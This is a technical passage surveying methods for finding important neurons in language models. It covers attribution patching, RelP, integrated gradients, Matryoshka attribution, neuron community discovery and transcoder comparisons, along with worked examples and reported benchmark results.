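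Other variants move the prompt's embeddings from counterfactual to original in steps and track each neuron's activation. Arora and colleagues consider conductance arguably the most principled of these. It multiplies the slope at each step by the neuron's change in that step, then adds up the results. A common shortcut multiplies the average slope by the neuron's total change, which fails if the change is sudden. For example, if a neuron stays at 0 for nine steps, while the slope is 1, and jumps to 2 in the tenth, when the slope is 0.1, conductance gives 0.2 and the shortcut gives 1.82.

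Some of the best-known early claims about neurons in language models relied on integrated gradients. In 2021 Damai Dai and colleagues used it to look for "knowledge neurons" in BERT, which are MLP neurons that express a particular fact. They scored neurons on fill-in-the-blank prompts, using zero as the baseline, and kept those that scored highly across different wordings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

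In 2024 Jingcheng Niu and colleagues argued that this did not show that the neurons store knowledge. The same procedure also found neurons for grammatical patterns, such as agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun. Editing the neurons often shifted probabilities without changing the model's top answer. A high attribution score is evidence that a neuron affects the prediction of a token on the prompts tested, but it doesn't show whether the neuron's effect reflects a stored fact or a grammatical pattern.

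### RelP

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the single backward pass of attribution patching but change what it computes. They replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Arora and colleagues developed the same approach at about the same time and applied it to individual neurons. The forward pass stays as it was, and the backward pass treats some quantities as constants:

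| Part of the model | Rule in the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | Hold the divisor at its actual value |
| Activation function | Hold the ratio of output to input at its actual value |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights at their actual values |
| Gate | Halve the gradient that goes to each of the two multiplied factors |

In the saturated example, an input of 3 gives an output of 1, so RelP uses a ratio of 1/3 instead of the slope of 0. The score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. This is exact because the counterfactual activation was zero. For other values, the ratio can mislead:

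| Counterfactual n (original n = 3) | True effect | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The first three rules make every step except the gate linear. For a linear function without constant terms, multiplying each input by its slope and adding the results gives the output. For example, if y = 2x₁ + 3x₂, the two inputs contribute 2x₁ and 3x₂, which add up to y. Scores passed back through such a step therefore keep the same total, a property called conservation.

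A gated neuron multiplies two numbers that both depend on the block's input, so their shares add up to twice the activation. Suppose the frozen ratio for Swish is 0.9, the gate's input is 2, and the other factor is 3, so the activation is 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 5.4. The slope with respect to the gate's input is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which gives a share of 2 × 2.7 = 5.4. The slope with respect to the other factor is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which gives a share of 3 × 1.8 = 5.4. Halving the gradient brings the total from 10.8 back to 5.4. Without this correction, the total would double again at every gated block along a path.

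Conservation applies to the total score at a layer, including the part carried by the residual stream, so the scores of neurons in one MLP block need not add up to the output. It also holds only when scores use the whole activation. With a counterfactual prompt, RelP multiplies the same coefficients by a difference in activations, and the totals can change from layer to layer. Individual neurons' scores can be wrong even when the total is correct.

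Freezing parts of the model also hides any effect a neuron has by changing those parts. RelP would therefore miss how the neuron in GPT-2 medium partly switches off an attention head and how entropy neurons change the model's confidence.

### How well RelP matches patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two fast methods with real patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about John and Mary. These are the correlations for MLP outputs in some of the models:

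| Model | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The striking result for GPT-2 Large is weak evidence about neurons, because the researchers patched the output of a whole MLP block at a time. That is a much larger change than patching one neuron, and a linear approximation is least accurate for large changes. Nanda had already found that the first MLP block in GPT-2 Small is especially hard to approximate linearly. The advantage was small in Gemma 2 2B, and in Qwen2 7B neither method matched patching closely.

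The experiment also left out the rule for attention, which Arora and colleagues use. The rule for normalisation may help less with neurons. In a toy model that only normalised its input, Kramár and colleagues found that freezing the divisor improved estimates for some large changes but mostly worsened them for small ones.

The better evidence for neurons is indirect. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues' circuits of neurons chosen with RelP reproduced subject-verb agreement more faithfully than circuits of the same size chosen with integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes instead of one. This advantage did not fully carry over to whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which uses these larger components, RelP and ordinary attribution patching both had an average CMD of 0.08 in Llama 3.1 (lower is better), compared with 0.10 at best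 for integrated gradients and 0.74 for a random ranking.

### A sequence to follow

For a single pair of prompts, the work can go in this order:

1. **Rank.** Score every node with AtP* or RelP and sort by absolute value. RelP adds only one backward pass, so it makes sense to compute both and merge the tops of the two lists. Over many pairs, ordinary attribution patching can replace AtP*.
2. **Patch the top.** Measure the real effect of each candidate, working down the list until the effects are too small to matter for the question. Report these measurements instead of the estimates.
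3. **Estimate what was missed.** Patch random subsets of the remaining nodes and calculate the largest effect that any of them could plausibly have. If the bound is too high, continue patching down the list or run more trials.

For a 20-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B, ranking takes the equivalent of about 40 forward passes. With 1,000 candidates and 5,000 random subsets, the total is about 6,000 passes, compared with 9.2 million for patching every node.

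The resulting list contains neurons that matter individually. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate estimates of separate effects do not imply a faithful circuit. This procedure would assign an effect of zero to both of the two neurons that could each produce the output alone, but a circuit that omitted both would fail.

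## Finding a small set of neurons that act together

The neurons with the largest individual effects don't always form the best set. Suppose four neurons favour " an" over " a". A and B can each add 3.0 logits, but having both adds no more than having one. C always adds 0.5 and D always adds 0.4. Scoring them one at a time gives very different results depending on the test:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
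| Logits lost if only this neuron is removed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Logits gained if only this neuron is restored | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The top two neurons when ranked by removal are C and D, which produce only 0.9 logits on their own. The top two when ranked by restoration are A and B, which produce 3.0. The best pair to keep is A and C, which produce 3.5, but removing them lowers the output by only 0.5 logits because B compensates. The best pair to remove in order to break the prediction is A and B. The smallest set of neurons that produces an output can therefore differ from the smallest set whose removal destroys it.

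Real neurons can be just as redundant. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, describe six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, each in a different layer, that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". On 100 prompts, they zeroed all the other MLP neurons in those six layers, apart from four that matter on a large share of all text. They then tried all 64 combinations of the six and measured how far the output moved from the model's normal prediction:

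| Neurons kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The layer 14 and layer 5 neurons | 0.07 |
| The layer 14 neuron alone | 0.68 |
| The four others, without layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons changes the result by 4.5, but removing any one of them changes it by at most about 0.01. Other groups depend heavily on a single neuron. In a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

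Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, measure such joint effects by subtraction:

interaction = effect of changing both − effect of changing the first − effect of changing the second

If removing A and B together has an effect of 3.0 but removing either one alone has no effect, their interaction is 3.0 − 0 − 0 = 3.0. Researchers found both positive and negative interactions between pairs of attention heads and between pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Small, so adding up individual effects can underestimate or overestimate a joint effect.

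Testing every possible set is infeasible, because the number of ways to choose 200 of the 459,000 neurons at one token position in Llama 3.1 8B has more than 750 digits. A greedy search, which repeatedly adds whichever neuron helps most, would take about 92 million forward passes for one prompt. It can also get stuck. A greedy search by removal would pick C and D first, and could not then distinguish A from a neuron that does nothing.

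### Learning one ordering for every set size

Gradient descent offers a way around the search. Instead of deciding whether each neuron is in or out, a mask-learning method gives each one a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together. Most such methods penalise large masks and have to be trained again for each set size. Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues introduced along with the compactness score, learns a single ordering that serves for every size:

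1. Give every neuron a score of zero.
2. Pick a random pair of prompts and a random budget k, anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of neurons.
3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k.
4. Run the model on the original prompt, but set each neuron to weight × its own value + (1 − weight) × its value on the counterfactual prompt.
5. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference, then return to step 2.

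The conversion in step 3 is a soft version of "keep the top k":

weight = σ(score + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The constant c is the same for every neuron, and the algorithm finds the value that makes the weights add up to k. With three neurons that have scores of 2, 0 and −2, the weights are:

| Budget | Score 2 | Score 0 | Score −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| k = 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

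Every weight rises with the budget, so the set for a small budget is always contained in the set for a larger one. After training, the soft weights are no longer needed. A circuit of 200 neurons consists of the 200 with the highest scores, with all the others set to their counterfactual values.

A neuron's gradient in step 5 depends on how far the other neurons are restored, so its score reflects what it adds to many partial sets. This doesn't fully solve the problem of the four neurons. If A and B are exactly interchangeable, they get the same gradient at every step and therefore equal scores. The ordering then can't place C between them, so it can't select A and C as the best pair.

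### The link to integrated gradients

Before training, all the scores are zero, so every neuron has the same weight, t = k/N, where N is the number of neurons. Let a be a neuron's own value and a′ its counterfactual one. The first gradient for its score is

t(1 − t) × [(a − a′) × slope at t − the average of this product over all neurons]

Integrated gradients averages the product (a − a′) × slope along its path. Averaging over random budgets does the same here, because each budget corresponds to a random point t on the path. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are therefore proportional to integrated gradients with a weight of 6t(1 − t) on each point, minus a constant that doesn't affect the order. The halfway point gets 1.5 times its usual weight, and a point a tenth of the way along gets 0.54 times its usual weight.

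From the second step on, the method restores higher-scoring neurons earlier, so the path changes as its estimate of which neurons matter improves. The method seems to work because of this feedback. On whole attention heads and MLP blocks, a version without learning performed about the same as ordinary integrated gradients.

The choice of training algorithm matters more for neurons than for larger components. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. With its default settings, this removes nearly all information about the size of a neuron's effect, so a neuron with a tiny but consistent effect can get updates as large as an important neuron's. Adam adds a small constant to the divisor, normally 10⁻⁸, to prevent division by zero. Raising this constant to 0.01 solved the problem by keeping updates small when gradients are small.

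### Results on the benchmark and on neurons

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests rankings on 12 model-task pairs. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include the sentences about John and Mary, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and science questions. Everything outside a circuit takes its value from a counterfactual prompt.

Matryoshka attribution got its leading score of 5.6 by ranking *edges*, the connections between components. It led on every combination, by 46% to 343%. When the components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, it averaged 2.06 on the public test set, compared with about 1.3 for integrated gradients with ten steps.

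These are CPR scores, and training on the logit difference encourages overshooting, which raises CPR. Arora and colleagues also tried training the scores to match the full model's output, measured by KL divergence. On ten tasks with heads and MLP blocks, this lowered the average CPR from 1.67 to 0.98, close to the value of 1 for a perfect match at every size. Average compactness was 0.52 with both methods. Training on KL divergence seems better for explaining what the model does, even though it would do worse on the leaderboard.

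The benchmark itself doesn't rank individual neurons, so they added a test that does. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, the four subject-verb agreement tasks, and four arithmetic tasks involving plain addition, months, weekdays and hours. Each neuron at each token counts separately. Averaged over the eight tasks, with about 5,000 backward passes per method, the results were:

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
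| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets favoured | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| AttnLRP, a relative of RelP | 1.63 | 0.54 |
| Attribution patching | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Differentiable binary masking, one size | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Node Pruning, one size | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Matryoshka attribution's large lead in CPR nearly disappears in compactness, the score that gives small circuits more weight. With uniform budgets, it does slightly worse than integrated gradients, possibly because it rarely trains on small circuits. The circuits that explain subject-verb agreement contain less than 0.05% of the neurons, and only two or three of 5,000 random budgets would be that small. Drawing the budget k so that each tenfold range is equally likely makes small circuits more common in training. This gives the best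 compactness in the table, but beats integrated gradients by only 0.02. The neuron test also left out RelP, which had beaten integrated gradients in the earlier agreement tests.

Integrated gradients therefore remains a strong and simpler option for finding a few hundred neurons. However, both it and Matryoshka attribution depend on the replacement values. When Arora and colleagues switched from counterfactual values to zero ablation, the gradient methods that had done well lost much of their advantage, but Matryoshka attribution still did well.

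### Arithmetic neurons that several tasks share

A circuit can score well without containing the neurons the model normally uses for a task, so it helps to have a case where other methods have already identified those neurons. In 2026, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues identified 28 of them in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons perform addition in base 10, and the model uses them for months, weekdays and hours as well as plain numbers. To find the month six months after August, it apparently adds 8 and 6 much as it would in a sum.

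According to Shilov and colleagues, Feucht's team first searched for the directions in the model's activations that carry the result, which are those along which swapping values between prompts changes the answer accordingly. The team then selected the neurons whose output vectors aligned strongly with those directions. These neurons fall into groups that represent numbers with repeating patterns of different periods.

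This search required tasks that people had chosen in advance, but a much simpler score finds many of the same neurons. Shilov and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the top token's log probability, took the absolute value, and averaged it over 256 prompts per task. They then checked the 40 highest-scoring neurons of the 14,336 in layer 18:

| Task | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
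|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93%) |

A random set of 40 neurons would include one of the 28 less than a tenth of the time. Matryoshka attribution also ranks the known neurons very highly, matching or beating integrated gradients, if it uses ordinary gradient descent or the larger constant in Adam. With Adam's default constant, it finds them no better than chance. The two masking methods that learn one size also do no better than chance, even though they had higher CPR scores than integrated gradients, so a high CPR is poor evidence that a ranking has found the neurons that are responsible for the model's behavior.

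The ranking is also less stable with zero ablation. With zero ablation on the months task, Matryoshka attribution still found the known neurons when trained with Adam, but not with ordinary gradient descent.

The table also shows that the weekday task involves about half of the neurons used for addition, and the hours task nearly all of them. Tasks overlap in larger components too. Arora and colleagues used the ranking of attention heads and MLP blocks from one task to build circuits for another, and this worked better when the two tasks' scores were more strongly correlated. For example, the same two attention heads, one in layer 15 and one in layer 16, ranked highly for subtraction, addition and months.

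Editing the addition neurons to change how a model adds is likely to change its answers about dates and times too, because these tasks share neurons.

### Sets that change an output

Matryoshka attribution looks for neurons to keep. Multi-component causal tracing looks for a set to *replace*, limited to a chosen size, so that the output changes as much as possible. Yan and colleagues also use a mask, but here a value of 1 means that a component takes its value from the counterfactual prompt. All the mask values start at 0.5, and gradient descent minimises

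1 / (1 + effect) + λ₁ × sum of m + λ₂ × sum of m(1 − m)

where m is one component's mask value. The first term falls as the effect grows, and it stays in a manageable range even if the effect becomes huge. The λ₁ term pushes every mask value towards zero. The λ₂ term is largest at m = 0.5, so it pushes each value towards either 0 or 1. If λ₁ is half of λ₂, for example, the two penalties together push values above 0.75 up and values below it down. Both penalties start small and grow during training, which gives the search time to explore before it has to commit. It ends once few enough components have mask values above 0.5.

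One test uses sentences such as "The technician told the customer that she", which can continue with the customer paying or the technician finishing the repair. The counterfactual prompt replaces "she" with "he". The effect is the relative change in the odds of the less stereotypical continuation. These are the results for attention heads in GPT-2 Medium:

| How the heads were chosen | Effect with 10% of heads | Effect with 40% of heads | Minutes |
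|---|---|---|---|
| Highest individual effects | +19.1% | +20.5% | 2.8 |
| Greedy search | +20.8% | +23.7% | 357 |
| Joint search | +20.3% | +23.3% | 1.6 |

The joint search performs nearly as well as the greedy search and is 229 times faster. It is also 1.76 times faster than testing each head separately. But the simple ranking achieves most of the effect, so interactions between heads matter only a little here.

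The paper reports far larger gains for what it calls MLP neurons, but these are different units from those in the research described so far. It counts 24,576 in GPT-2 Medium, or 1,024 in each of 24 layers, matching the width of the MLP block's output. The hidden layers are four times as wide, with 4,096 neurons each and 98,304 in total. Each of the paper's units is a coordinate of the block's output after the second matrix multiplication, so it mixes contributions from all the hidden neurons in its layer and lacks their privileged basis.

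The tests on these output coordinates use pairs of prompts, one with a profession and one with a gendered word, such as "The nurse said that" and "The man said that", and measure the odds of "he" over "she". In GPT-2 Medium, choosing up to 2.5% of the coordinates by individual effect multiplied the odds by about 63 on average, while the joint search multiplied them by about 1,300. With up to 5%, individual selection multiplied them by about 104 and the joint search by about 68 million. The joint search took about four minutes, and the individual tests took more than 17 hours.

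A 68-million-fold change is hard to interpret as a measure of how the model normally handles gender. The search rewards any combination that moves the output, and the most effective combination may mix activations from the two prompts into a state that neither prompt would produce. The joint search chose more coordinates from the first layer than the individual ranking did, and changes there pass through every later layer. The method is fast enough to be useful for finding candidates, but it needs to be tested on actual neurons, preferably with an objective that penalises overshooting the counterfactual prompt's own output.

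### Sets that hold an output in place

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for a set of units that keeps the model's next token the same when the prompt changes. They make many altered versions of a prompt by deleting or replacing words, and record how active each unit is and how much it contributes to the original output. They then go through the units in order of average contribution, fixing each one at a high activation and keeping it only if the model now predicts the original token on more of the altered prompts. Once the model does so on at least 90% of them, they stop adding units and try removing each one in turn.

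The paper calls these units neurons, but they are learned features from Circuit Tracer, a tool that replaces parts of the model with an auxiliary network trained to approximate them. In a sentiment task on Gemma 2 2B, fixing an average of 1.5 features preserved the output on 92% of altered prompts. Fixing the three features with the largest contributions preserved it on only 46%, and fixing the top ten lowered this to 31%.

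The percentage is high partly because the search continues until the percentage passes 90%. More importantly, the method fixes each feature at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation. This shows that the feature can force the output when its activation is far above its usual range, which is useful for steering, but not that it produced the output at its normal strength. Yu and colleagues chose the multiplier because it worked best, and tuned separate multipliers for the comparison sets.

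The search also misses features that only work together. If predicting a token requires two features, fixing either one alone brings no improvement, so the search discards the first before it reaches the second.

### Groups that recur across prompts

All of these methods start from a task that someone has chosen. Shilov and colleagues instead looked for neurons that repeatedly matter together on ordinary text, and only afterwards asked what they do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, with a smaller number of other sources such as code and quiz questions. The process, which they call neuron community discovery, has four steps:

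1. **Score each prompt.** Use the same gradient score as in the arithmetic test, at the last token only. Keep the top five neurons in each of the first 30 layers, or 150 per prompt.
2. **Link neurons.** Connect two neurons if they appear in these lists together much more often than chance would predict.
3. **Find groups.** Apply the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for dividing a network into densely connected clusters. Repeat this at six levels of detail and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.
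4. **Test the groups.** Ablate neurons on another 10 million prompts to see whether each group matters there.

The correction for chance in step 2 keeps common neurons from being linked to everything. If two neurons each appear on 100,000 of the 10 million prompts, they should coincide about 1,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of about 32. Coinciding 1,300 times would be about 9.5 standard deviations above chance. Two rarer neurons that each appear on 10,000 prompts should coincide only ten times, so 60 shared prompts would be about 16 standard deviations above chance. The rarer pair gets the stronger link despite sharing far fewer prompts. The researchers required at least five shared prompts and a score of at least eight. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, each in the lists for more than 20% of prompts, because these were still too common to belong to one group.

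In step 4, a group has to pass three tests on the same prompt and within the same set of layers. Each uses zero ablation at the last token and measures how far the output distribution moves:

| What is set to zero | Required KL divergence |
|---|---|
| The group | At least 0.7 |
| All MLP neurons in those layers except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |
| All MLP neurons in those layers except the group and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |

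The second row guards against a trivial success. If the layers barely affect the prediction, any group would appear sufficient to replace them.

This search found the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel. The complete group passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", zeroing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Zeroing all 86,016 neurons in those layers except the six and four always-on neurons gave 0.053. Zeroing the six as well gave 3.15, which is less than zeroing the six alone, so some of the other neurons evidently make the prediction worse when the group is missing.

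Most of the thousands of groups are small, often with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers, although some extend over about 15 layers. These examples show what happens when a group is ablated:

| Function | Neurons | End of the prompt | Top prediction before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "five envelopes so that there" | are (100%) → is (65%) |
| Copying a name | 7 | "should check the" | Delta (100%) → location (85%) |
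| Addition | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three (88%) → four (65%) |
| Multiplication | 42 | "799 = 17 x" | 47 (100%) → 43 (51%) |
| Suppressing "fraction" | 2 | "we could conceivably give" | fractions (21%) → fractions (74%) |

The multiplication group is also active in unit conversions, such as predicting "68mi" after "112km (". A researcher who started with a list of multiplication problems might not have thought to check unit conversions.

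At least one group passed the tests on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. A prompt counts if a group accounts for what the MLP neurons in a single layer contribute while the attention heads and all other layers run as usual, so this result doesn't mean that the groups fully explain a tenth of the model's predictions. Requiring passing groups in at least four layers lowers the share to 8.7%, and requiring them in at least twelve lowers it to 3.3%. With groups limited to 16 neurons, the share is 6.7%.

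Chance accounts for much of the groups' success. In a smaller experiment with a million prompts, the researchers shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups passed on about 3% of prompts, compared with 10% for the real groups. A shuffled group can still contain a neuron powerful enough to pass the tests largely by itself, so some of the real groups may also pass mainly because of one neuron. Groups chosen by activation size alone did slightly worse than the shuffled ones.

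The groups also handle grammar and fixed phrases more often than reasoning. Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, classify 5,281 of them. About 42% completed common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% suppressed particular tokens. Only 3% handled grammar, but these accounted for 15% of the prompts that the classified groups covered. Retrieval and computation accounted for less than 4% of the groups and 3% of the prompts. The researchers warn that the labels may be wrong or too broad. The method also finds frequent behaviours more easily, so the proportions may reflect the search more than the model.

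At each level of detail, the clustering puts a neuron in only one group. A single group can't capture all the roles of a neuron that helps with, for example, both sums and dates, and repeating the clustering at other levels only partly solves this. The method also examines only the last token, so on the question about the state containing Dallas, it could find neurons that promote "Austin" at the end but would miss any that retrieve "Texas" at the position of "Dallas".

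## Choosing between neurons and learned features

A neuron that helps with both sums and dates is hard to describe briefly, and many neurons have a far wider mix of roles. Researchers have usually responded by training a second network to break the model's activations into less mixed units, called learned features. These are often easier to describe than neurons, but they only approximate what the model computes, and research from 2026 suggests that many of them are close copies of neurons.

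### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x, such as the output of an MLP block, and rebuilds it from a small number of fixed vectors:

fᵢ = ReLU(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error

The input vector eᵢ and the constant bᵢ determine how active feature i is, and dᵢ is its output vector. There are usually many times more features than coordinates in x. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on feature activations, so only a small fraction of the features are active on any token. With so many features, the network can use separate ones for things that activate the same neuron, such as Korean text and academic citations.

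The error is the part of the MLP block's output that the features do not reproduce. Suppose the block raises the logit of " an" relative to " a" by 2.0, and the active features account for 1.7 of that. The other 0.3 comes from the error term, which has no description. Neurons have no error term, because their contributions add up to exactly the block's output.

Autoencoders also make it hard to trace a path through an MLP block. A feature typically combines a great many neurons, so the effect of a feature before the block on a feature after it passes through all of their nonlinear functions. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the block. It computes its features from the block's input and trains their sum to match the block's output, so it is in effect a much wider MLP block with few active neurons. If transcoders replace the real blocks, and normalisation is left aside, feature i adds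 this much to the input of a later feature j at the same token:

fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Only the first factor depends on the prompt. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) also checked whether transcoder features are harder to understand than autoencoder features. They looked at 50 random features of each kind from Pythia 410M, without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features.

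### Anthropic's feature graphs

When several layers work on the same concept, separate transcoders for each layer find nearly the same feature repeatedly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic therefore trained cross-layer transcoders in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version had 30 million features and imitated the MLP blocks of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

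To draw an attribution graph for one prompt, researchers replace the model's MLP blocks with a transcoder, hold attention weights and normalisation at the values they take in the original model on that prompt, and add the transcoder's errors back as extra nodes. The output then matches the original model's exactly. For example, an 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Its graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and from those features to one that promotes "DAG".

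The error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In the 18-layer model, the best transcoder left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token on average. In Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. Without the error nodes and frozen values, the 18-layer replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. However, the test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or gave its prediction a probability above 80%.

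Adding the errors back makes the output match the original model's, but the mechanism may still differ. When Ameisen and colleagues disturbed both versions of the model in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers. Freezing attention also means that a graph can't show why the model attended to a particular token. Tracing neurons with RelP freezes attention too, so this limitation is no reason to prefer neurons.

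Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps in the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into the first layer. This simplified the graph but hid a series of steps in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism. The model first checks whether exactly one of a and b is true, and likewise for c and d, then uses a second layer to check whether both results are positive. The transcoder reproduced every output without activating any second-layer features. The sparsity penalty favors this because once an early feature is active, letting it contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty. The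 evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but a cross-layer transcoder can leave out an unwritten intermediate step like Texas.

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons at reproducing the model and on automated interpretability scores. However, for this comparison they set every neuron below an activation threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that nobody had tried the same gradient-based tracing with the full set of neurons, and that weakly active neurons can matter too.

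### The subject-verb agreement experiment

In their agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with autoencoder features. They used four types of sentence:

| Where the subject is | Prompt | Correct and incorrect verb |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the verb | The parents | are / is |
| Before a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
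| Before a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |

The candidate nodes were neurons; raw coordinates of the MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual stream; or features from autoencoders trained on those three kinds of vector. The autoencoders came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many features as the vectors had coordinates. For each type of node, they kept the k nodes with the highest average scores on the 300 training pairs, mean-ablated the rest, and tested the resulting circuit on the other 40 pairs. They repeated this for many values of k.

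The circuit could include an autoencoder's error term as a node if the term scored highly enough. This probably favoured the autoencoders, because a single error node can restore everything the features missed in a vector.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. RelP closed this gap, with about 200 neurons giving near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. Earlier circuit studies used MLP outputs as their neuron baseline, and testing these wrong coordinates seems to explain part of neurons' poor reputation.

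In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits made of neurons were again much smaller than those made of MLP outputs, and close in size to those made of autoencoder features. In the 2B model, using an autoencoder with 65,000 features instead of 16,000 made little difference to circuit size. Without the partner sentences, neurons kept their advantage over other raw coordinates under both zero and mean ablation.

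These scores depend only on how many nodes it takes to reproduce the behaviour, so 200 confusing neurons would score as well as 200 clear ones. Arora and colleagues examined a 500-node circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars" and found some neurons with an obvious role, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. Others are more confusing, such as the neuron with the fourth-highest score at the subject, whose automatic descriptions mention chemical production for positive activations and French verb forms such as "pourrait" and "va" for negative ones. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

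Subject-verb agreement is also a test that favours neurons. Each prompt follows a template and has two known candidate answers, and grammatical number matters so often in text that some neurons may well be dedicated to it. The Texas example is some evidence that neurons also work for factual recall, because the groups of neurons matched the groups of features Anthropic found in Haiku. The evidence is less encouraging for rarer concepts.

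### Features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output vectors both closely match those of one neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma 3, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of features, depending on model size, but 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were much rarer in early layers.

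The features that don't match a neuron are less dependable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights, then counted how many features from one run had a close match in the other:

| Features in each transcoder | Features found in both runs | Of these, neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
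| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of features that recurred, to 2% of the total. In this type of transcoder, many of the features that did not recur had barely moved from their random starting directions.

Another test compared how the real block and a public transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The responses had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity was also about 0.3 with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with the other features alone. This is evidence that the neuron features account for most of what the transcoder gets right about the block's local behaviour, although the researchers didn't test larger interventions.

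More accurate reconstruction doesn't always mean better predictions, either. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons at each token and passed their combined output through a trained linear map. This method matched the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. The comparison is a little unfair to transcoders, because the researchers trained the map partly to match the model's predictions.

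Transcoders have a clear advantage over neurons in detecting specific phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature's top-activating text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron's almost never did. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more of them because of its experts, but still succeeded in only 20.1% of cases.

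Transcoders can also separate the roles of a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three such neurons. The transcoder combined groups of two to four neurons into features that responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

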